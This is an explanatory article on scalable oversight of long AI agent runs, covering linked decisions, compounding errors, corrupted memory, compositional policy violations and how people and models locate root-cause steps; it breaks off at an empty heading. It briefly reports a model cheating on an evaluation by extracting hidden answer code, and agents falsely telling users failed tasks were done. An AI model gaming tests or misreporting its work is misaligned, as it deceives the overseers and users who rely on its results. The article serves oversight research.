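# Scalable oversight of long agent trajectories with linked decisions, and the value of supervising the hardest cases

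## What it means to oversee a long agent run

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions and reading their results. Ordinary software, called the harness, passes the task to the model, runs each command the model writes (such as opening a file or executing a program), returns the output and asks for the next action. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or a limit on time or cost stops it. Agents now take on tasks that would occupy a skilled person for days, and someone has to decide whether the results are good. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably or affordably judge unaided.

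### Trajectories, steps and sessions

A step is one recorded action or message, together with its result. A trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps, covering everything the agent saw, wrote and did on the task. A reviewer is a person who judges a trajectory, and a model judge is a model that does the same job.

Long work often spans several sessions, each a continuous period of work. A new session starts with only what the agent saved in files, notes or memory. The agent no longer has the rest (the rows it looked at, the options it rejected and why), but a reviewer can still read it in the trajectory.

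A model that can read more text at once can still have this problem. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against conflating the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next. The first is a property of the task, the second is a property of the model, and the third depends on the whole system. If nobody saved anything from the last session, even a model with a very large reading capacity starts again with no record of the work. A harness that keeps summarising the work so far can get a model with a small reading capacity through a very long task, at the risk that a summary omits something important.

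Linked decisions can make a trajectory hard to judge, while length alone does not. Decisions are linked when the correctness or effect of one depends on others in the trajectory, so a reviewer who judges each one alone can miss a fault in the whole. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws a similar distinction on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, which involves linked decisions because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

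### How long agents now work

METR rates an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put leading models, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not support any figure above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

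These hours measure a task's difficulty, not the agent's running time, which METR says is typically several times shorter when the agent succeeds. The estimates are loose. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and notes that METR often has to guess the human time for the longest tasks.

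The bigger limitation for oversight is that METR built its original suite from self-contained tasks that a program can score. Even these tasks can require judgement to score. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and the time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Most work outside a benchmark is messier. As Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tasks at a real workplace often connect to other tasks, and people may disagree about whether someone did them well. The November update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none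 of the evaluations useful.

Company data also show that agents attempt long work and fail at real tasks often enough that somebody needs to be able to tell the failures from the successes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and on 35% of those worth four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter standard of 80% success and calculates a task length of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google.

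### An invented example: forecasting hospital beds

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A hospital gives an agent 10,000 records of past stays and asks how many beds the hospital will need. The agent works over four sessions.

In session 1 the agent finds that 800 of the records lack a discharge date. Without that date it cannot compute how long the patient stayed, so it drops the 800 records, saves the other 9,200 in a new file and leaves itself the note "data cleaned". In session 2 it opens the new file and calculates an average stay of 5 days. In session 3 it multiplies that average by the 100 admissions the hospital expects each day. In session 4 it writes in its report that the hospital needs 500 beds.

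The multiplication is correct. If 100 patients arrive every day and each stays five days, the hospital holds the last five days' arrivals, or 500 people, on any given day. The problem is the average length of stay, which leaves out the 800 dropped stays. The example stipulates that these stays were long, but the agent never found that out.

| Records | Stays | Average stay | Total days in a bed |
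|---|---|---|---|
| With a discharge date | 9,200 | 5 days | 46,000 |
| Without a discharge date | 800 | 20 days | 16,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 6.2 days | 62,000 |

The agent removed 8% of the records, which accounted for about 26% of the days patients spent in a bed. The true average stay is 6.2 days, so the hospital needs 620 beds, 120 more than the figure in the report.

Every calculation after session 1 is correct for the data it received, so a reviewer who checks the average against the saved file, or checks the multiplication, will find no error. The deletion also looks reasonable, since analysts often drop incomplete records. If the 800 stays had also averaged 5 days, the forecast would have been 500 with or without them. Whether the deletion was a mistake depends on which patients lacked a date and on what the later sessions did with the remaining records, and a reviewer can't see either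 from that step alone. The deletion is the root-cause step of this trajectory, meaning the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which no later step repairs.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, the attempt is given a score called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for instance by running tests on code. For other tasks, the reward has to be based on human judgement. People cannot grade every attempt in a large training run, so developers commonly collect human judgements on a sample and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the rest. It also tends to learn any mistakes that people made consistently in their judgements.

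A small calculation shows what this does to individual steps. Suppose the agent attempts the hospital task four times. In three attempts it drops the 800 records and reports 500 beds. In the fourth it traces the missing dates and reports 620. A reviewer who sees only the reports, and who finds 620 oddly high, gives the first three a reward of 1 and the fourth a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.75. In one common and simple form of training, every step in an attempt receives the same weight:

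weight = reward of the attempt − average reward

Each step in the three faulty attempts therefore gets +0.25, and each step in the correct attempt gets −0.75. Training makes steps with positive weights more likely in similar situations and steps with negative weights less likely. As a result, it reinforces the deletion as much as the correct multiplication that followed it, and it discourages tracing the missing dates.

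If the reviewer instead judges correctly, the average falls to 0.25, so each step in the good attempt earns +0.75 and each step in the faulty ones earns −0.25. This is much better, though the correct multiplications in the faulty attempts are now penalized too. Correct multiplications also appear in good attempts, so these undeserved penalties tend to cancel out, but this takes many attempts. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

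Both versions of the reviewer gave outcome feedback, meaning they judged only the final result. Process feedback is a judgement of the steps the agent took to get there. With it, a reviewer could mark down the deletion and approve the multiplication within the same attempt, and training would not need repeated attempts to separate their effects. However, someone has to read the steps or train a model to score them (a process reward model).

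The extra effort of reviewing individual steps is easier to justify as runs get longer. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, whether the trajectory has five steps or five hundred. Chen and colleagues find that, in every part of the literature they survey, signals based only on the outcome become less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by constructing signals for individual steps. They also warn that if the step-level signals used to train an agent and those used to evaluate it share a mistaken assumption about what counts as progress, the mistake will distort both and the evaluation will not reveal it. This could happen with the hospital agent if everyone involved regarded dropping incomplete records as good practice, because process feedback helps only when the reviewer recognises a bad step as bad.

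### Scalable oversight and its two uses

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. One is an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". The paper's abstract uses the label "scalable supervision", but Google Research's post presenting the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, uses "scalable oversight", and that name lasted. In this original sense, the problem is how to train a system well with limited human oversight.

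Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. This moved the emphasis to the reviewer's competence more than the cost of review, since a reviewer might spend all day on the work and still get it wrong. In the paper's experiments, people answered two sets of questions that specialists could answer but that neither the model nor the unaided participants could answer reliably. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done by themselves. That is encouraging, although answering a question is very different from judging a trajectory with hundreds of steps. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives the expense of frequent human evaluation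 and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour as the two reasons the field exists.

The hospital example is mostly a problem of the older kind. Any competent analyst who looked at the 800 deleted records and asked who those patients were could find the fault, but would first have to read through four sessions of work in which nearly everything is correct. METR's evaluations give some idea of how long such reading takes. The roughly 1,000 agent runs behind one time-horizon measurement could in theory finish in about a day, but METR says the process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment and tasks break and several people must check the runs that its software flags as suspicious.

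In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he had worked on at OpenAI, Leike (2024) reduces oversight to answering a yes-or-no question when nobody knows the correct answer, such as whether a human came to harm during an agent's long trajectory. He points out that waiting for the outcome is not an acceptable way to settle that question. Much the same is true for a hospital that would learn the true number of beds only by running out of them.

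A good answer to the yes-or-no question can serve as a training signal, or it can help someone who means to rely on a deployed agent check its finished or ongoing work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) frames scalable oversight in terms of the first use, as providing accurate supervision in training for tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Leike mentions both when he describes how developers already use models as judges, as reward models during training and as monitors after release.

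The same reviewer can be adequate for training an agent but inadequate for checking its deployed work. In training, developers can choose which attempts to judge and discard the rest, and an occasional careless verdict does little damage if the errors are random. Verdicts that are always wrong in the same direction are far more serious, because training turns the error into a habit that the agent brings to every later task. In deployment, users receive even the runs that nobody has judged. The verdict must also arrive before the hospital acts on the forecast, and a single miss leaves the hospital 120 beds short, even if the reviewer is accurate on average. However, a reviewer who finds the deletion in time can send the forecast back and have the agent redo it.

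Because checking takes time, people overseeing a deployed agent also have to decide which moments to check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that most research on scalable oversight concerns how to provide it, whereas the paper studies when a person should step in on an agent that is already acting.

Practice lags behind the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight protocols in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production. It also reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that research agents produce.

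## How an early decision shapes later steps and sessions

The deletion in the hospital example changed a forecast the agent wrote three sessions later. How far back a reviewer has to look depends on how the decisions connect.

### How decisions become linked

Most simply, a later step can use an earlier step's output, as when the agent computes its average from the file it saved in session 1. A later step can also carry over an assumption from an earlier one. When the agent applied that average to all future patients, it assumed, without writing it down, that the 800 people it had dropped stayed about as long as everyone else. Saved notes also link steps, because the note "data cleaned" gives the agent in session 2 a reason not to examine the file again.

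Steps can depend on each other without passing anything along if they draw on the same budget. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on any one purchase without approval, and up to $250 in a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the $100 limit and none depends on what the others bought, but they total $270, so whether the agent may make the third purchase depends on the first two.

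A dependency graph shows such links. Each decision or piece of data is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if changing A could change B. The main line of the hospital graph is:

10,000 records → deletion of 800 → saved file of 9,200 → average stay of 5 days → 500 beds → report

Two shorter branches join this line. One runs from the deletion to the note "data cleaned", and then to the agent's choice in session 2 not to check the file. The other runs from the 100 daily admissions to the bed count. If the admissions figure were wrong, the bed count would be wrong too, but the average stay would not change. A reviewer who doubts the bed count of 500 therefore has to check the admissions figure and also follow the main line back past the saved file to the deletion.

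The graph shows how far a mistake can spread, but not whether a given step is wrong. Its arrows would be the same if the 800 dropped stays had averaged five days.

Reviewers of real trajectories don't get such a graph. A trajectory records the order of the steps but doesn't show which ones influenced later steps, since an agent may read a note without acting on it. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for the arrows by experiment. They change or remove one saved record, hold the agent's other information fixed and have the agent plan its next action again. If the action changes, they call the record decision-critical. A model's output can vary between identical runs, so one changed plan is weak evidence. The test also measures only influence, not accuracy, so somebody still has to check whether a decision-critical record is true.

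### The simple model of compounding errors

A common estimate of how length affects reliability ignores the graph. It assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability p and that a single error ruins the run, so a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a run of 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sets out these assumptions and turns the formula round to find the length of task, H, that an agent completes at a chosen success rate, s. Setting pᴴ = s gives:

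H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, H is about 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so an improvement that looks negligible on a single-step test can matter a great deal over a long run. The paper also reports that real models violate the assumptions, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

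Repair can make a large difference. If an agent with 99% step accuracy caught and fixed nine out of ten errors before they did any harm, only one step in 1,000 would leave an error behind, and about 90% of 100-step runs would succeed. But the agent needs some sign that something has gone wrong, such as a program crashing. The hospital agent's deletion produced a tidy file and a plausible average, so the agent had no reason to go back. An average repair rate includes all the crashes, so it probably overstates the protection against errors that give no such sign.

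Errors also cluster. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong. If each step fails independently, 37% of 100-step runs contain no errors. If instead all the errors fall in one run in ten, which gets 10% of its steps wrong, the average is still 1%, but 90% of runs contain no errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding is a "useful null model" and not a confirmed law, and that long tasks may tend to go either fairly well or catastrophically wrong. One of their examples is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was.

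The same mistake can recur in separate attempts at a task. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes errors that come from gaps in a model's knowledge, which look alike each time, from errors that vary between attempts. Running a task several times and taking the most common answer removes many of the varying errors but keeps the recurring ones. If an agent tends to drop incomplete records, ten runs of the hospital task may all return 500 beds, and their agreement would be very weak evidence that the figure is correct.

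The simple model's most important omission for a reviewer is the persistence of errors. It counts each step as right or wrong in itself, but the hospital agent's later steps computed correctly from misleading data. If the run had 100 steps and only the deletion was at fault, a reviewer who opened ten steps at random would have a one-in-ten chance of seeing the deletion, and might well approve it even then. A reviewer who read only the last few steps would miss it. LongRCA Bench, covered in the next section, measures how far the root-cause step lies from the end of a run.

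### Errors that persist through memory

Only saved files, notes and memory carry a mistake from one session to the next, so researchers can alter a single record and measure the effect. Peng and colleagues gave a coding agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, 150 tasks along with stored records about each project. They repeated the tasks with one record corrupted and everything else unchanged. A corrupted record might state that a branch of the code is unprotected, which leads the agent to overwrite shared work that the project's rules protect. The agent acted correctly and safely in 80.7% of cases with accurate memory and in 38.7% with the corrupted record. The share of cases with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. Deleting the record cut unsafe actions to 9.3% but raised correctness only to 45.3%, because the agent then lacked information it needed.

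To follow the error across sessions, the researchers built 32 sequences of four tasks and cleared the conversation and working files after each task, so that only the agent's memory carried over. The agent completed 91.7% of the second, third and fourth tasks correctly with accurate memory, and 1.0% with corrupted memory. These tasks depend so heavily on memory that an agent without any completed none of them. The result therefore shows how completely a false record can control later work, but provides little evidence of how often this happens.

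An overseer would normally block the bad action, but that doesn't solve the problem. When the agent had to ask for approval before acting on false records, it took no unsafe actions, but it got only 36.0% of cases right and the false record stayed in memory for the next task. The researchers' system, StateWise, checks influential records against the current state of the project or asks the developer, then writes the correction back to memory. With StateWise, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks in the sequences. This works well when there is a reliable way to look the fact up, as there is for whether a branch is protected. It is much harder to look up whether 800 missing discharge dates matter.

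A record can also cause failures even if it was true when the agent saved it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and email services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored the people invited to an event in a field called "attendees", and the other used "guests". After completing a task on one version, an agent received a similar task on either the same version or the other one. The agent was not told about the switch, and the services accepted outdated requests without an error message. The researchers ran 12,624 episodes with six models. When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time, agents with valid experience 100%, and agents with outdated experience 23%.

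Complete documentation raised newcomers' success rate to at least 88%, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. They copied their earlier request instead of checking the current instructions. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, they told the user the task was done. A reviewer of such a trajectory would find a request that was correct at the time, a later request in the same form, and a report of success. The fault is visible in the stored calendar entry, which has no participants.

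Xu and colleagues found the same failure whether the experience was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or saved skills, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks. Having the agent check the stored result after each change helped, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The services in the study were designed to ignore the old field without returning an error, and a service that rejected the field would have alerted the agent to the problem. This design is plausible, since the researchers cite earlier tests in which four out of five commercial interfaces ignored a field they did not recognise.

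Deleting a bad record may not be enough if the agent has already drawn new conclusions from work that the record influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. An agent stores a faulty rule, follows it in later tasks, and then derives another faulty rule from the record of those tasks. A hospital agent might save the rule "drop stays without a discharge date", follow it for a year, and then infer from that year's forecasts that hospital stays are short.

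The researchers' evidence for the full cycle is thin. In most of the settings they logged, new rules were more often associated with failure when a suspect rule had been available during the work that produced them. They call this comparison descriptive because difficult tasks could explain both. They also gave an agent deliberately wrong rules for 30 tasks. It succeeded on 20%, compared with 23% without rules, a difference of about one task. With correct rules, it succeeded on 40%.

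There is better evidence that keeping rules can hurt performance. In four comparisons, agents did better when they discarded their rules after each task than when they stored them. The smallest gain was from 92.7% to 96.0% and the largest from 26.7% to 54.7%. Some of the stored rules may have been false, or they may not have suited the next task.

An error can also stop appearing in a model's replies while it remains in memory. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in the third turn of 15-turn conversations with two small models. In the next turn, the share of replies that repeated or relied on the error was higher than in matching conversations without it, by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. After 12 turns, the difference had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory, and direct questions about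 the fact could still elicit it after it had disappeared from ordinary replies.

The researchers then tried to repair the damage in one of the models, three turns after planting the error. Correcting the conversation alone removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring the memory alone removed 70.2%, and doing both removed 98.3%. The experiment used conversations with models far weaker than today's leading agents, so the percentages may not apply to those agents. Still, the results give reviewers a reason not to treat a few clean recent outputs as proof that an earlier error is gone.

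It is less clear how often memory causes failures in ordinary use. Peng and colleagues had a model search 100 real coding sessions for chains in which outdated information led to a failed task, an unsafe change or a correction by the user. The model proposed 60, and 40 remained after a check of the cited passages, though the researchers describe even these as candidates. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) uses 76 coding tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. Manual inspection of failed runs with five memory systems found 115 in which memory visibly shaped the wrong decision, typically because the agent followed a remembered solution without reassessing it. That count doesn't show how often memory causes such failures.

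### When every step passes and the whole run fails

In the cases so far, some record or decision was wrong by the time the agent used it. A run as a whole can also break a rule even when every step passes its own check. Kurady and colleagues call this a compositional policy violation. The three $90 purchases are one example.

Their insurance case is closer to ordinary office work. An insurer requires a manager to review any application with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years before quoting a price. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the agent responsible for referrals correctly sends the application on for an automatic quote. A second document arrives with a valid claim for $75,000 from the same five years. Another agent reads it correctly but isn't responsible for applying the referral rule. The total is now $285,000, which is over the limit, but the referral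 check has already run and nobody repeats it. The insurer issues the quote without a manager's review.

This run has no obvious root-cause step. The $210,000 was under the limit and the $75,000 claim was genuine, but no one compared the total with the limit after the last document came in. A reviewer who grades the recorded steps one by one will miss that omission. Credit assignment is also difficult because no recorded step deserves the blame.

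In another of their cases, blame depends on the order of events. An application contains four irregularities, and the insurer escalates any application with three or more. Three components each remove one irregularity for a defensible reason, so only one remains and the insurer does not escalate. Any single removal would have left three, and the insurer would still have escalated. The second removal takes the count below the threshold, whichever component makes it.

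Kurady and colleagues argue that no improvement in single-step checks can detect such violations. This is true almost by definition if a check has access to only one step. The agent that reads the $75,000 claim could catch the breach if it also had the running total and the referral rule, but they reply that this would no longer be a single-step check. They add that moving the check to the end works for a single quantity, but not when an insurer has several checks on quantities that become final at different times. The dispute is partly about words, but in practice whoever does the checking needs the rule and all the relevant figures together.

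The paper comes from a vendor, runctrl.ai, and argues from cases its authors constructed. The arithmetic shows that such violations are possible, but the paper has no data on how often they occur.

In the insurance case, checking the whole trajectory before the result takes effect would catch the error, and the check is easy. A program can add up the losses in the original documents, compare $285,000 with $250,000 and stop the quote. The detector that Kurady and colleagues propose works this way, keeping the full history and recalculating from the original records instead of using figures from earlier steps. A similar recount at the hospital would at least show that the average covers 9,200 stays, not 10,000.

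This kind of whole-trajectory check fails when nobody can write the rule in a form a program can apply. The hospital could forbid its agent to drop more than 5% of the records, which would have caught the deletion of 8%. But that rule would also have blocked the deletion of 800 ordinary stays. And it would have allowed the deletion of 400 records with an average stay of 40 days, although the hospital would then need 640 beds and the forecast would be further off than before. The hospital wants the agent not to remove records in a way that distorts the forecast. Applying that standard takes some knowledge of who the patients are and what the forecast is for.

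Kurady and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An insurer's policy may refer to "material" exceptions, and their detector then needs a person or a model to interpret that prose standard and decide whether an exception is material. A model judge that reasons in the same way as the agent it is checking may reach the same conclusion and report no violation.

A person may judge more independently, but only from the material in front of them. In another constructed case, an application starts with five facts that bear on the decision. A series of summaries, each faithful to the one before, leaves only one of those facts in the file that reaches the underwriter, who decides whether to accept the risk. One summary keeps a past loss of $180,000 but omits that it is still under investigation. The underwriter reads the file carefully and accepts an application that the original documents gave good reason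 to refer. Chen and colleagues describe a similar loss within agents, when a harness condenses a long context and drops safety constraints that the user set at the start. Going back to the original documents would prevent the mistake, but Kurady and colleagues concede that deciding the case again from those documents costs nearly as much as deciding it without automation.

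## How well people judge long trajectories

Reviewing a long trajectory can involve three different tasks. With the hospital forecast, a reviewer might have to decide whether 500 beds is right, find the step that made it wrong, or notice that the agent should have asked someone before dropping 8% of the records. A person can be good at one of these tasks but bad at another. For example, a ward manager might see at once that 500 is too low but not know where the error came from.

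### Deciding whether a run succeeded

People have most trouble with a result that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two of the functions. For another two it wrote faulty code that failed the automatic checks, and for the other two it wrote faulty code that passed them, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

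The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't, so a supervisor would have learned very little by asking how confident they were. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have helped a bit more. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they fixed.

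Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded than on those where they failed (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the fault after finding it, so the gap overstates how much longer they searched.

The researchers showed all participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, but the study had no group without feedback, so it is hard to tell whether feedback or practice caused the improvement. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure is based on only six people.

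Each of these tasks involved a single function and took a few minutes, so nobody had to connect a deletion in one session with a multiplication two sessions later. People would probably do no better on a long run with a fault that is equally hard to notice, although a professional responsible for a hospital may check more carefully than a volunteer in a laboratory.

A reviewer can do better with an explicit list of what success requires. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each run by a desktop agent against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. The judge then doesn't have to decide what counts as success, but still needs the right evidence. Agents that work through typed commands leave few screenshots. When Hu and colleagues gave a model judge the terminal output and action logs as well as the screenshots, GPT-5.5, as the agent,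 scored 85.0% on one set of desktop tasks, compared with a published 45.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the higher one counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

A rubric helps only if it includes the right criteria. In the hospital case, someone would have to think to check how many stays the average covers.

### Finding the root-cause step

Explaining a failure takes much longer than reading the final report. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with software engineering and debugging experience marked the errors in 148 trajectories. They spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trajectory and found an average of 5.68 errors in each. The researchers paid $12.66 per trajectory.

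Even at that pace, the annotators can't have read everything. The raw logs averaged about 287,000 tokens for research tasks and 617,000 for coding tasks, where a token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through 10,000 words in 40 minutes, which is less than 5% of the average research log and about 2% of the average coding log. Skipping most of a raw log may be sensible, since it contains a lot of formatting and repetition, but annotators have to choose what to skip before they know where the errors are.

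*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites *TRAIL* for a much higher figure, about two hours per coding trajectory. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different parts of the work.

*TRAIL* requires finding every error in a trajectory. Finding only the root-cause step is a narrower task, and people often disagree about which step it is. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed trajectories, averaging 156 steps, from five existing sets of agent tasks. The root-cause step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps followed it in 28.4% of the trajectories, so a reviewer reading backwards from the end would often have to go through dozens of steps to reach it.

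The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a trajectory. At least two students independently annotated each of 294 trajectories, which gave 310 pairs of answers to compare. The two students named the same step in 40.3% of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Only 31 of the 185 disagreements were near misses of five steps or fewer.

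Much of the disagreement was about which agent or role was to blame. In these runs, several agents or roles share the work, such as one that plans, one that acts and one that checks. Two students chose the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same role, but only 3.8% of the time when they blamed different roles.

One of the trajectories shows why reasonable people might differ. A user wanted a three-day trip for under $1,200. The accommodation agent recorded $317 as the total for two nights, when it was the price per night. Later steps kept the figure. A manager agent corrected a separate $100 mistake in the food and activities budget but left the lodging figure unchanged. The flights cost $596 and the lodging actually cost $634, so the trip was over budget at $1,230 before food was included.

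The official root cause is step 73, where the agent first misread a nightly price. But that price was for a property the agent didn't end up choosing. At step 74, it recorded the price of the one it did choose. A student who picked step 74 would have counted as disagreeing. The search results also didn't show whether prices were per night. The task set's definitions specify this, so someone with only the trajectory could suspect the error but not confirm it.

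A reviewer looking for the root cause must also set aside errors that are real but didn't cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed trajectories and found an average of 7.62 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the critical one in each run. A reviewer who stops at the first error will therefore often blame a step that did no lasting harm.

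Qi and colleagues then built a larger collection, with three annotators for each trajectory. They report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. These results are much more encouraging than the students' 40.3%, but the statistics, tasks and annotation rules all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the annotators.

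The published labels also make the task look easier than it is, because they leave out runs that were hard to judge. Qi and colleagues accepted a label only if at least two of the three annotators agreed, which left 1.8% of the customer-service runs and 8.1% of the coding runs without a usable label. Zhang and colleagues dropped 60 of 1,200 trajectories at their final check, for reasons that included ambiguity nobody could resolve. An overseer would most want to know how well people judge runs like these.

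In *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single annotator labelled each of 1,243 failed web-research runs, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. Because the exact step of an error can be ambiguous, the researchers let annotators mark a short range of acceptable answers around it. They also had a model propose likely error regions before the annotator decided. This saves time, but people tend to agree with a machine's suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this bias, called anchoring. Zhang and colleagues avoided its most direct form by giving their students model-written summaries of what happened, without any opinion about the cause.

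People agree more when they check errors that have already been flagged than when they have to find the errors themselves. Pisupati and colleagues had three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, check errors flagged by a model judge. For each error, they decided whether the judge had the right step and the right explanation, the right step only, or neither. On the 15 trajectories that all three annotated, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa. They still needed 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory, and the study did not cover errors the judge missed.

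### How automatic methods look for the root cause

If finding the step takes a person half an hour, it is natural to ask a model. Zhang and colleagues gave each method the task and the complete trajectory of a failed run and scored the step it named, with the following results on all 1,140 runs:

| Method | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 7.6% | 19.9% |
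| Read the log one step at a time | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Repeatedly halve the log | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| Trace dependencies between steps (FALAT) | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Combine layered context with a vote among analyses (ECHO) | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA) | 24.1% | 37.4% |

RCTA, the researchers' own method, first cuts the log into segments of at most about 80 steps. A model summarises each segment and lists steps that might be relevant to the failure, and another model call combines the summaries into an outline of the run. The program then fetches the original text of up to 80 listed steps from the log, so the final judgement doesn't rest on summaries alone.

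RCTA also looks for the instruction that led to each candidate step, and attaches the nearest earlier message in which a planning agent told another agent what to do, if there is one. A final model call compares the step with the instruction. It names the instruction as the root cause if the second agent followed an instruction that already contained the error, and the step if it departed from a sound instruction. RCTA then checks that the named step and any quoted instruction exist in the log.

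With other models, RCTA reached at most 31.5% on a fixed subset of 200 runs. In one test on that subset, the excerpts included the root-cause step in 63% of cases, but the model named it in only 28%, so finding the right passages is not enough. Repeating the whole procedure on 30 trajectories gave the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

On the 294 trajectories with several annotators, RCTA matched a randomly chosen student's answer 23.5% of the time on average, while two students matched each other 40.3% of the time. The students had an advantage, though, because they could also see how the original benchmark had scored the run.

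Qi and colleagues' method, TrajDebug, follows each error through the run. It flags a step only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and whatever that statement contradicts, such as a user's instruction or an earlier result. It groups repeated appearances of the same mistake, then checks whether the agent later fixed it and whether it did lasting damage. A model then picks the critical step from the errors that did damage or took more than half of the run to repair. On the long coding runs, TrajDebug identified the critical step 24.4% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the best model given the whole log.

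An imprecise diagnosis may still be useful. When Qi and colleagues turned the diagnoses into advice and had agents retry the failed tasks, success rose by 10.8% on average. For the hospital agent, "check who the missing patients were" would be good advice even if the method had traced the failure to the wrong session.

### Noticing a choice that needed approval

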